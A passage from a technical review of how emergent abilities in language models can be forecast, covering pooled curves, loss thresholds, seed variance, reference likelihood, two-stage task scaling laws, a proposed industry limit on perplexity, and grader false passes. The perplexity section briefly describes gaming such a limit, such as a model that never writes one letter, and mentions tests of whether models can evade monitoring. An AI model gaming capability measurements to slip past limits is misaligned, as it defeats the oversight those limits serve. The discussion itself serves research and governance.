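| 0.607 | 0.00005 | 0.303 | 1.42 |
| 0.779 | 0.0067 | 0.393 | 1.28 |
| 0.882 | 0.082 | 0.482 | 1.28 |
| 0.939 | 0.287 | 0.613 | 1.49 |
| 0.969 | 0.535 | 0.752 | 1.72 |

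For either problem alone, the factor would be 2 in every row. The average slows down as the easy problem approaches its ceiling, then speeds up when the hard one starts to contribute. A researcher who had only the last four models would see accelerated emergence.

With this mix, the turn comes at an average success rate of about 39%, so pooling could not explain acceleration at 1%. The turn comes much earlier with other mixes. If one question in 20 has $c = 1$ and the rest have $c = 20$, it comes at about 3%. If the other 19 are only slightly harder than the first, with $c = 2$, it comes at about 0.02%. With this last mix, the slope of the plot rises from 70% of the true exponent at the turn to 92% at an average success rate of 2.4%.

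A single slightly easier question could therefore bend a 20-question curve even at the low success rates where researchers would use PassUntil. This does not show that pooling caused the five concave curves. A pooled curve should slow down before it speeds up, unless the smallest model is already past that turning point. Its slope also never exceeds the exponent that the problems share. Fitting each question separately would directly test whether pooling is the cause. PassUntil already collects the necessary data, though some of the 20 questions would have few passes in the small models.

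### A threshold in the training loss

The explanations so far all assume that some underlying quantity changes smoothly, but other researchers have found what look like real thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a group from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets. On each dataset, the three models' scores fell along a single curve when plotted against loss.

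On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The group also trained 28 smaller models, none of which got clearly above chance on these four datasets.

The researchers checked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both showed the same turning point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain that this improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options, and lower is better. A model that always chooses A with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore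 halve without the model getting any better at identifying the correct answer. Only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge, and the models did not achieve that until they passed the threshold.

This is strong evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, at least for multiple-choice exams. The evidence is much weaker for GSM8K, because the group scored those problems by exact match and didn't use repeated sampling. The flat stretch on GSM8K may hide a small, rising success rate that PassUntil could detect.

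A sudden ability to answer multiple-choice questions can't fully explain a threshold on MMLU, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved smoothly from the start. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of the tasks explains the difference.

Because loss is easy to extrapolate, a known loss threshold would be useful for forecasting. But forecasters cannot locate the threshold from models that have not reached it. Developers also cannot reuse the figure of 2.2, because loss values depend on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it.

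### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A flat average may also hide opposite trends. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) tested 56 openly available models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on hard questions got worse before it improved, while performance on easy ones improved, got worse and then improved again. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions started improving again, at about the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

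They suggest that models first learn a tempting wrong approach to the hard questions. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one.

Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast accuracy. They fitted one polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the point of take-off. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, while an ordinary sigmoid fit missed it.

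The result is encouraging, but it is not a forecast, because the researchers located the take-off by eye from the full set of models and chose the shapes of the polynomials to suit the patterns they had seen. A developer whose models are all below the take-off would not know where it occurs or which shapes to use.

Part of the pattern may also come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined a question as hard if the models below the take-off did badly on it. If some of those poor results were bad luck, larger models would do better on the same questions just because the sorting didn't use their results. Likewise, questions that looked easy through good luck would seem to get harder. Sorting the questions with half of the small models and plotting the results of the other half would test this.

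The results also depend on the measure. The main analysis rescales each model's probabilities so that those of the listed options add up to 1. Without this step, performance no longer worsened with scale in any group on two tasks, arithmetic and questions about Persian text, but MMLU still showed a flat stretch and a sharp rise. Three tasks without a sudden improvement showed no opposing trends between groups even with the rescaling.

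### Training the same model again

Most scaling plots show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than those used in training.

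At many sizes, models trained with different random seeds split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The most common score jumped suddenly as size increased, but the share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A plot with one model per size could therefore show either a smooth climb or a sharp jump, depending on the seeds. The split remained when a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, replaced exact match.

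There was also a real threshold, with successful models appearing abruptly once the network had at least three layers or at least two attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. This threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

A test on real language models gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of the two. With 5% MMLU data, most models scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more. With over 20% MMLU data, all scored around 25% or above. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored in that range with only 10% MMLU data.

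The models that scored near zero had not learned the answer format, so the split partly reflects format rather than knowledge. These runs also shared most of a pretrained network, so they may differ less from one another than models trained from scratch would.

PassUntil estimates how often one trained model solves a problem, so repeated sampling cannot remove uncertainty about how a new training run will turn out. Suppose half of all runs at some size yield a solve probability of 0.9 and the other half yield 0.01. Unlimited sampling from one model will measure its solve probability very precisely, but the next run is equally likely to yield either value. A forecaster could estimate the share of successful runs by training many models at each size, but this soon becomes too expensive.

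### Smooth averages made of sudden steps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* explains how loss could fall smoothly even if every skill appears suddenly. It assumes that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Suppose the $k$-th quantum is needed for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A network that has learned only the first $n$ quanta still does badly on the predictions that need later quanta, which make up a share roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the number of quanta a network can hold grows in proportion to its parameter count, the reducible loss follows a power law in model size.

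The researchers demonstrated this with 500 artificial subtasks. In each, a network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, but at different scales, and the average loss followed a power law.

If a problem depended on a single quantum, its solve probability might stay flat until the model learned that quantum, and the increase could not be predicted from small models. But in the Pythia models, loss on most tokens improved at several scales, which the researchers take to mean that most predictions draw on several quanta. That would make the curves more gradual, but they would not necessarily follow the task scaling law.

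Berti and colleagues describe two further studies with differing results. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 12 benchmarks using public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and another with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But these leaderboards mix many model families, and if each family had a threshold at a different size, the overall trend would still look gradual. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found that how well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly as either model size or the share of biographies increased. The changes also appeared in validation loss, so they did not depend on a pass-or-fail score.

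*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers weaker evidence of sudden change. It reports that a network with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, shifted suddenly from producing fragments to producing real words, and that this shift was not visible in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so gradual progress on characters could produce the same result. The study also covered only one model size.

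### Looking inside the network

Berti and colleagues favour a stricter test of emergence proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), which requires an identifiable mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. On this view, no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of this kind. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive saved checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models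 never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters succeeded.

When performance jumped, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the few earlier tokens that mattered. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the gain. They found similar behaviour on three other tasks, including one in which the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

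This supports the idea that a new internal mechanism can change a model's performance quickly, and the evidence comes from an intervention rather than a curve fit. It does not support the assumption in Hu and colleagues' theorem that each circuit improves according to the task scaling law, since these attention patterns appeared abruptly. The changes also happened during training, at times that varied with the seed, so they do not imply an equally abrupt change with model size.

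The experiment also doesn't rule out early warning. Baherwani and colleagues describe the probability before the jump as very small but not zero, so repeated sampling could detect an early rise in it.

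## Can the probability of a reference answer replace repeated sampling?

At a solve probability of 0.0001, repeated sampling takes about 10,000 answers to find one pass, or about two million tokens if each answer is 200 tokens long. When a problem comes with a known solution, an evaluator can instead run the model once over the solution's 200 tokens and record the probability it gives to each token. The product of these probabilities is the reference likelihood, the chance that the model would write exactly this solution when sampled at temperature 1.

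Measuring the probability of a reference answer involves no sampling error, and a probability of one in a trillion is as easy to measure as one in ten. It also doesn't require running generated code or judging answers. But the probability that a model produces the reference answer can differ greatly from the probability that it solves the problem.

### Other answers also pass

Suppose a problem asks for a function that doubles a number, and the reference solution is `return x * 2`. The table shows invented probabilities for two models.

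| Output | Passes? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return x * 2` (the reference) | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| `return 2 * x` | Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| `return x + x` | Yes | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| `return x ** 2` | No | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | No | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **Solve probability** | | **0.16** | **0.60** |

Model B solves the problem almost four times as often as model A but gives the reference answer half as much probability. If B were the next larger model in the same family, a forecaster who looked only at the reference answer's probability would conclude that the family was getting worse.

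The solve probability is the total probability of all token sequences that pass. The reference is one of those sequences, so its likelihood is a lower bound on the solve probability at temperature 1. A single run over the reference does not show how far the solve probability exceeds that bound.

Even when only one string is correct, a model can produce it through different token sequences, as in Hu and colleagues' example of "123". A grader accepts all of these sequences, but evaluators normally compute the probability of only the standard one. The omitted probability is likely small for most answers, because models learn from text that is nearly always tokenized in the standard way.

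The gap between the reference answer's probability and the model's success rate is much larger when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If a reference solution has 150 tokens of working and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the solution's likelihood is $0.8^{150}$, or about 3 in a quadrillion. Yet the model might reach the right answer half the time by wording its steps differently. Scoring only the final answer, with no working before it, doesn't solve the problem, because that measures whether the model can answer without reasoning first.

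The probability of a reference answer can still be useful for forecasting if the gap between it and the success rate changes predictably as models grow. Hu and colleagues relied on this assumption when they used reference losses for problems with too few passes, as did Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues when they fitted a reference-likelihood formula to the Pythia models. Both groups still had to sample answers to measure the gap.

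### Multiple-choice tests have a different difficulty

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because random guesses often pass, but these tests don't need repeated sampling anyway. The full list of possible answers is known, so an evaluator can read off the probability of every option and calculate three scores from them:

1. The correct-choice probability is the correct option's probability divided by the total for all the listed options.
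2. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in all the options' shares of that total, so lower is better.
3. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Here the reference answer is the only correct one, so its likelihood covers every correct answer, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to give each wrong answer. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same question.

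| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Correct-choice probability | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option rises steadily, but all three scores get worse before they improve. The medium model has learned to assign more probability to plausible answers, which raises the probability of one wrong option more than that of the correct one.

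Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that scores track training compute less closely when they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly a family's scores correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The share was even lower for accuracy.

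The Brier score did no better than the correct-choice probability, even though it is continuous and Schaeffer had used it in the mirage paper to make jumps disappear. A smooth score can still be hard to predict because it depends on how probability moves among the wrong options as models grow. The researchers conclude that forecasters must predict those probabilities too, and suggest that scaling laws for wrong options may be possible.

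However, correlation with compute is an imperfect measure of predictability. If every model in a family answers a question correctly, accuracy on that question doesn't correlate with compute but is easy to forecast. Averaging over a whole test also smooths out many of the reversals on single questions.

### From compute to task loss, and from task loss to accuracy

Some forecasters have predicted multiple-choice accuracy fairly well without modelling the wrong options separately. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first predicted the task loss, then used it to predict accuracy. The task loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens reduces the effect of the tokenizer.

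The first stage predicts task loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second stage converts the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

$L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve, not the irreducible loss. The curve starts near the guessing rate for weak models and levels off for strong ones. Bhagia and colleagues fit all the constants separately for each test. They took this form from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which used it to forecast accuracy only on ARC-Challenge.

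To fit the two formulas, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data. The targets were OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the targets. The targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the ladder's largest run, so the extrapolation was far longer than Hu and colleagues' 2.5-fold one.

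Forecasts for both targets were within two percentage points on four of eight tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, the test in the Llama 3 report, where they were about 17% too low. The averages exclude two other tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, which the researchers dropped because their measurements were noisier.

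The choice of intermediate measure greatly affected the prediction error, and no single measure was best. Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text cut the relative error from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, in line with Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' argument. It improved forecasts on some tests, but on MMLU the relative error for the smaller target model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. The two findings are compatible because the probabilities of wrong options help determine accuracy but are harder to extrapolate, so including them can make forecasts worse.

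Forecasting accuracy directly from parameters and data, without first predicting loss, gave average errors above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found direct fits more accurate than two-stage ones, but they had larger models to fit and extrapolated over a shorter distance. The ladder models were sometimes too weak to show where the S-curve levels off, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. Forecasts from models this weak depend on such an assumption about the top of the curve.

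The ladder can give developers some warning of which forecasts will fail before they train the large model. The researchers measured how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Tests with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82.

### Following an expert's solution

Reference likelihood weights every token in a solution equally, although some tokens are routine and others contain the key step. Patel and colleagues used the same kind of run to calculate 80 proxies, combining ten measures with eight weighting schemes. The measures compare a model's predictions with an expert's text, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's top five, or how confident the model is when it prefers another token. The weighting schemes emphasise different tokens, for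 example rare ones or those where the model is uncertain.

The approach can distinguish between weak models because following a solution is easier than finding one. At each token, the model is given the expert's work so far, and it may predict the next step even if it would never have reached it by itself. For the same reason, a good proxy score doesn't show that a model can solve the problem. A model might also score well because its training data included text from the expert or text in a similar style.

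The first test ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in competition mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three strong openly available models wrote the expert solutions. The researchers used scores on four benchmarks to choose or combine proxies, then predicted the models' ranking on the other two, and repeated this for every possible split. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

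| Predictor | Mean rank correlation | Fitted to benchmark scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | No |
| rBridge | 0.33 | No |
| One proxy | 0.54 | Yes |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 | Yes |
| All 80 proxies combined | 0.81 | Yes |

The gap between 0.81 and 0.36 is large, but the comparison favours the proxies. The researchers fitted the combined proxies to benchmark scores from a random 60% of the models, about 11, and then tested them on all 18, including those 11. With 80 statistics per model, a fitted ranker could partly learn which of those 11 models are strong in general. Strong models also tend to do well on every benchmark, so ranking models by their average score on the four known benchmarks might work well, but the main results don't include that baseline.

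They also tested whether proxies from tiny models can predict which training data will produce the best larger model. They used DataDecide (Magnusson et al., 2025), a testbed with 25 collections of training text and models of many sizes trained on each. The goal was to predict how the collections would rank by the benchmark scores of models with 1 billion parameters. With models of about 4 million parameters, the best proxy ordered more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the collections by small models' benchmark scores instead took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

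The previous best method on this testbed was rBridge, from Koh and colleagues (2026), a reference loss that gives more weight to tokens the expert model considered probable. Evaluators therefore need the expert's probabilities, which companies often don't release, while Patel and colleagues' method requires only the expert's text. rBridge succeeded on DataDecide but scored 0.33 on the 18 reasoning models, which suggests that reference losses work best when the models differ in only one respect. The DataDecide models differ only in their training text, whereas the reasoning models also differ in design, size and later training.

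The advantage on DataDecide is probably somewhat overstated. Patel and colleagues chose among the 80 proxies after seeing the results, and the best of 80 will usually look better on the 25 collections used to choose it than on a new set. They acknowledge that no single proxy was best in every setting.

### Rankings and scores

The first two tests of the proxies produce rankings, and a good ranking may not show how high the scores are. The rank correlation can be perfect whether the models score between 1% and 3% or between 60% and 90%. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two datasets. But a developer who wants to know whether the next model will pass a test 5% or 50% of the time needs a method that predicts a score, such as PassUntil or the two-stage method. DataDecide comparisons and rBridge's weighted loss don't predict scores unless somebody fits a further curve from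 the proxy to the score.

Patel and colleagues did fit such a curve in their third test, the 18-fold extrapolation within one training run. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for compute.

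The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right, and on ARC-Easy it missed by 4.9 points, while the loss curve missed by 0.1. The test also appears to use the proxy's actual value at the end of training, which a real forecaster would have to predict first. That may be feasible, since the chosen proxies followed smooth power laws when the researchers extrapolated them to about four times the compute. But all this evidence comes from one model family at one size. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves also carry over from small models to large ones, which is the kind of forecast PassUntil makes.

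### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In November 2026, OpenAI made a consequential proposal to use a model's token probabilities in place of its test results. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

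Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, even though models' abilities improved considerably in those earlier years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

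Kaplan made the same objection in Anthropic's reply of 4 December, partly using OpenAI's data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
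| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum abilities but not its maximum. Loss doesn't capture anything the model learns after pretraining. Reference likelihood has the same weakness as a measure of solve probability because it leaves out other correct answers. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe.

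Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap from 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together predicted the models' capability scores well. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

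Comparing companies would also require a common measurement. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. This seems fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for tokenizer differences and got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

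Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing Z. An auditor would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan would also share loss data, but wants limits to draw on the capabilities of fully trained models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

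## What distorts the measurement of very small success rates?

A grader that passes one wrong answer in 10,000 is accurate enough for ordinary tests, but it greatly inflates very small success rates. If a model's solve probability is 0.5, the measured rate will be 0.50005. If it is 0.00001, the measured rate will be about 0.00011, which is eleven times too high, because false passes outnumber real ones by ten to one.

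If $p$ is the solve probability and $f$ is the chance that a wrong answer passes, the measured rate is $p + (1-p)f$. For a weak model, false passes add about $f$ to the measured rate, however weak the model is. Failing correct answers has the opposite effect and removes a fixed share of the real passes.

| True solve probability | Measured rate if 1 in 10,000 wrong answers passes | Measured rate if 30% of right answers fail |
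|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50005 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.000007 |

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 30% figure. It found that a widely used evaluation program from EleutherAI marked about 30% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong. An error like this would spoil a comparison between two strong models graded by different programs, but it barely affects the growth rate from one weak model to the next. False passes do hide that growth. Between the last two rows of the table, the true rate differs tenfold but the measured rate differs less than twofold.

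False passes also distort forecasts. Suppose five models, each larger than the last by the same factor, follow the task scaling law with solve probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00014, 0.0011, 0.0053 and 0.018. If one in 10,000 wrong answers is falsely passed, the first two models score 0.00011 and 0.00024. A line through those scores on the log-minus-log plot gives 0.0018 for the fifth model, a tenth of the true value.

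### Lucky answers

In Emoji Movie, the grader passes any output that contains the film's title, and some titles are common words such as "it", so a model can pass by luck. Hu and colleagues found that large and small models passed these problems at similar rates, so they removed the problems. The 2.4B model's average score on the remaining 41 problems was 0.0026. Keeping just one problem that it passed by luck a tenth of the time would have raised the average to 0.0049.

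Luck may also have affected scores on Date Understanding. A model that copies the year from the question and picks a day at random will be right about once in 365 tries, or 0.27% of the time. The 2.4B model scored 0.35%, which is close to that rate but doesn't show that it was guessing. Some of the improvement with size could come from learning to write a plausible date in the right format, so the task may not suit a method that requires random guessing to score zero.

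Numerical answers are often easy to guess. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model passed every problem when given 8,192 tries, but guessing at random among the 30 values would pass 97% of the problems within 100 tries.

Guessing might also explain part of a result in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). Pythia-160M, a very small model, passed 0.27% of MATH problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model passed a single problem in 10,000 tries, even with 12 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia saw too little code in training. A short number is also much easier to guess than a working program.

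Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only problems that a model solves at least some minimum share of the time. That works for judging reliability, but it discards the rare successes that PassUntil is designed to measure. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead requires the right answer to appear more often than it would by chance. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, although it requires more than the one or two passes at which PassUntil stops. An additional check that would take little extra work is to grade each problem's answers against the targets of other problems, where any pass must be luck. This check would miss guesses that use clues in the question, such as the year.

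### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right number through an invalid argument. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model passed more problems when they increased the number of samples per problem from 1,024 to 13,312. They had GPT-5 compare the model's reasoning with human solutions, and it found that none of the additional passes had valid reasoning.

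In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. They found flawed reasoning behind right answers more often on harder tests, and more often when they counted a problem as solved if any sample passed than when a separate scoring model picked one answer. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of these flaws than a general model with 70 billion, so the rate did not simply fall with model size. However, they used a strict standard that counted a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps.

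Other hand checks were more reassuring. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined hard questions that a model had passed after many tries. At least one pass had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 questions in one set and five of six in another. This is good evidence that the model could solve those questions, but weaker evidence of how often it did, because the other passes on the same question may have been luck.

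Having another model check the reasoning is cheaper than using people, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a pass only if the reasoning passes such a check. But model judges are far too lenient for measuring rates near one in 100,000. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine such calls accepted 53%. Extra votes didn't help because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

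These wrong answers came from a capable model, and a tiny model's nonsense should be easier to reject. But the results still count against Hu and colleagues' suggestion to use GPT-4 as the grader for PassUntil, unless someone first measures how often GPT-4 passes wrong answers.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests are stricter than model judges, but incorrect programs can still pass them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed HumanEval's tests and ran them on HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same problems. In one problem, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

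Weaker models had a larger share of false passes. The false share also grew with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems within a few tries and the later passes came from harder problems. PassUntil takes the most samples on these harder problems.

Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, because false passes can still make up a larger share of a weak model's passes. If a weak model writes a correct program 1% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 60% of its passes are false. If a strong model is correct 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passes are false.

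False passes don't always flatten the curve. If better models write wrong programs that are closer to correct, false passes will increase with model size and look like progress. The effect should vary greatly between problems, since Stroebl and colleagues traced most of it to a subset of problems with poor tests.

PassUntil makes this distortion fairly easy to reduce. It yields only one or two passing samples per problem, so an evaluator can run each one through the longer HumanEval+ tests and keep sampling if it fails.

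### Removing awkward problems

Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 problems they had drawn for Emoji Movie and three of the 50 for Date Understanding. They call these problems "distracting", meaning they differ drastically from the rest in the ability they require or how the grader treats them.

There is a strong case for removing the nine films, because the grader counted lucky answers as successes. The researchers used a word list from a standard software package to identify the titles, so they had little room to choose which films to remove.

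Removing the date problems is more debatable, because a copied date is still a right answer and the grader was working properly. Hu and colleagues removed them because a model needs only to copy the answer. In one, the question states that tomorrow is 10/16/1924 and asks for tomorrow's date. But one of the three doesn't fit that reason, because the model has to combine two clues, the day (9/7) and a mention of the 2003 American football season.

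Removing these problems could matter a lot when the average score is 0.35%. One extra problem with a solve probability of 0.3 would nearly triple that average. The extra problem would also make the test a mixture of easy and hard problems, which a single curve fits badly. If researchers can drop any problem that behaves unlike the others, the remaining problems will tend to follow the law the researchers are testing.

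Hu and colleagues say they chose which problems to remove by reading them, so no information from the 2.4B model leaked into the forecast. They also compare the removal to OpenAI's grouping of HumanEval problems by difficulty, but grouping allows a forecast for easy problems, which removal leaves out.

The forecasts would be more convincing if the researchers wrote down an exclusion rule before sampling from any model, applied it mechanically, and published forecasts with and without the excluded problems. For the films, a grader that required the title in a fixed place at the end of the output might make most exclusions unnecessary, because the word "it" in the reasoning would no longer count as an answer. None of this affects the HumanEval forecasts, for which the researchers report no removals.

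### Sampling settings can make success impossible

Besides temperature, the main sampling setting that affects a solve probability is truncation, which prevents the software from choosing improbable tokens. Top-k truncation keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they add up to one.

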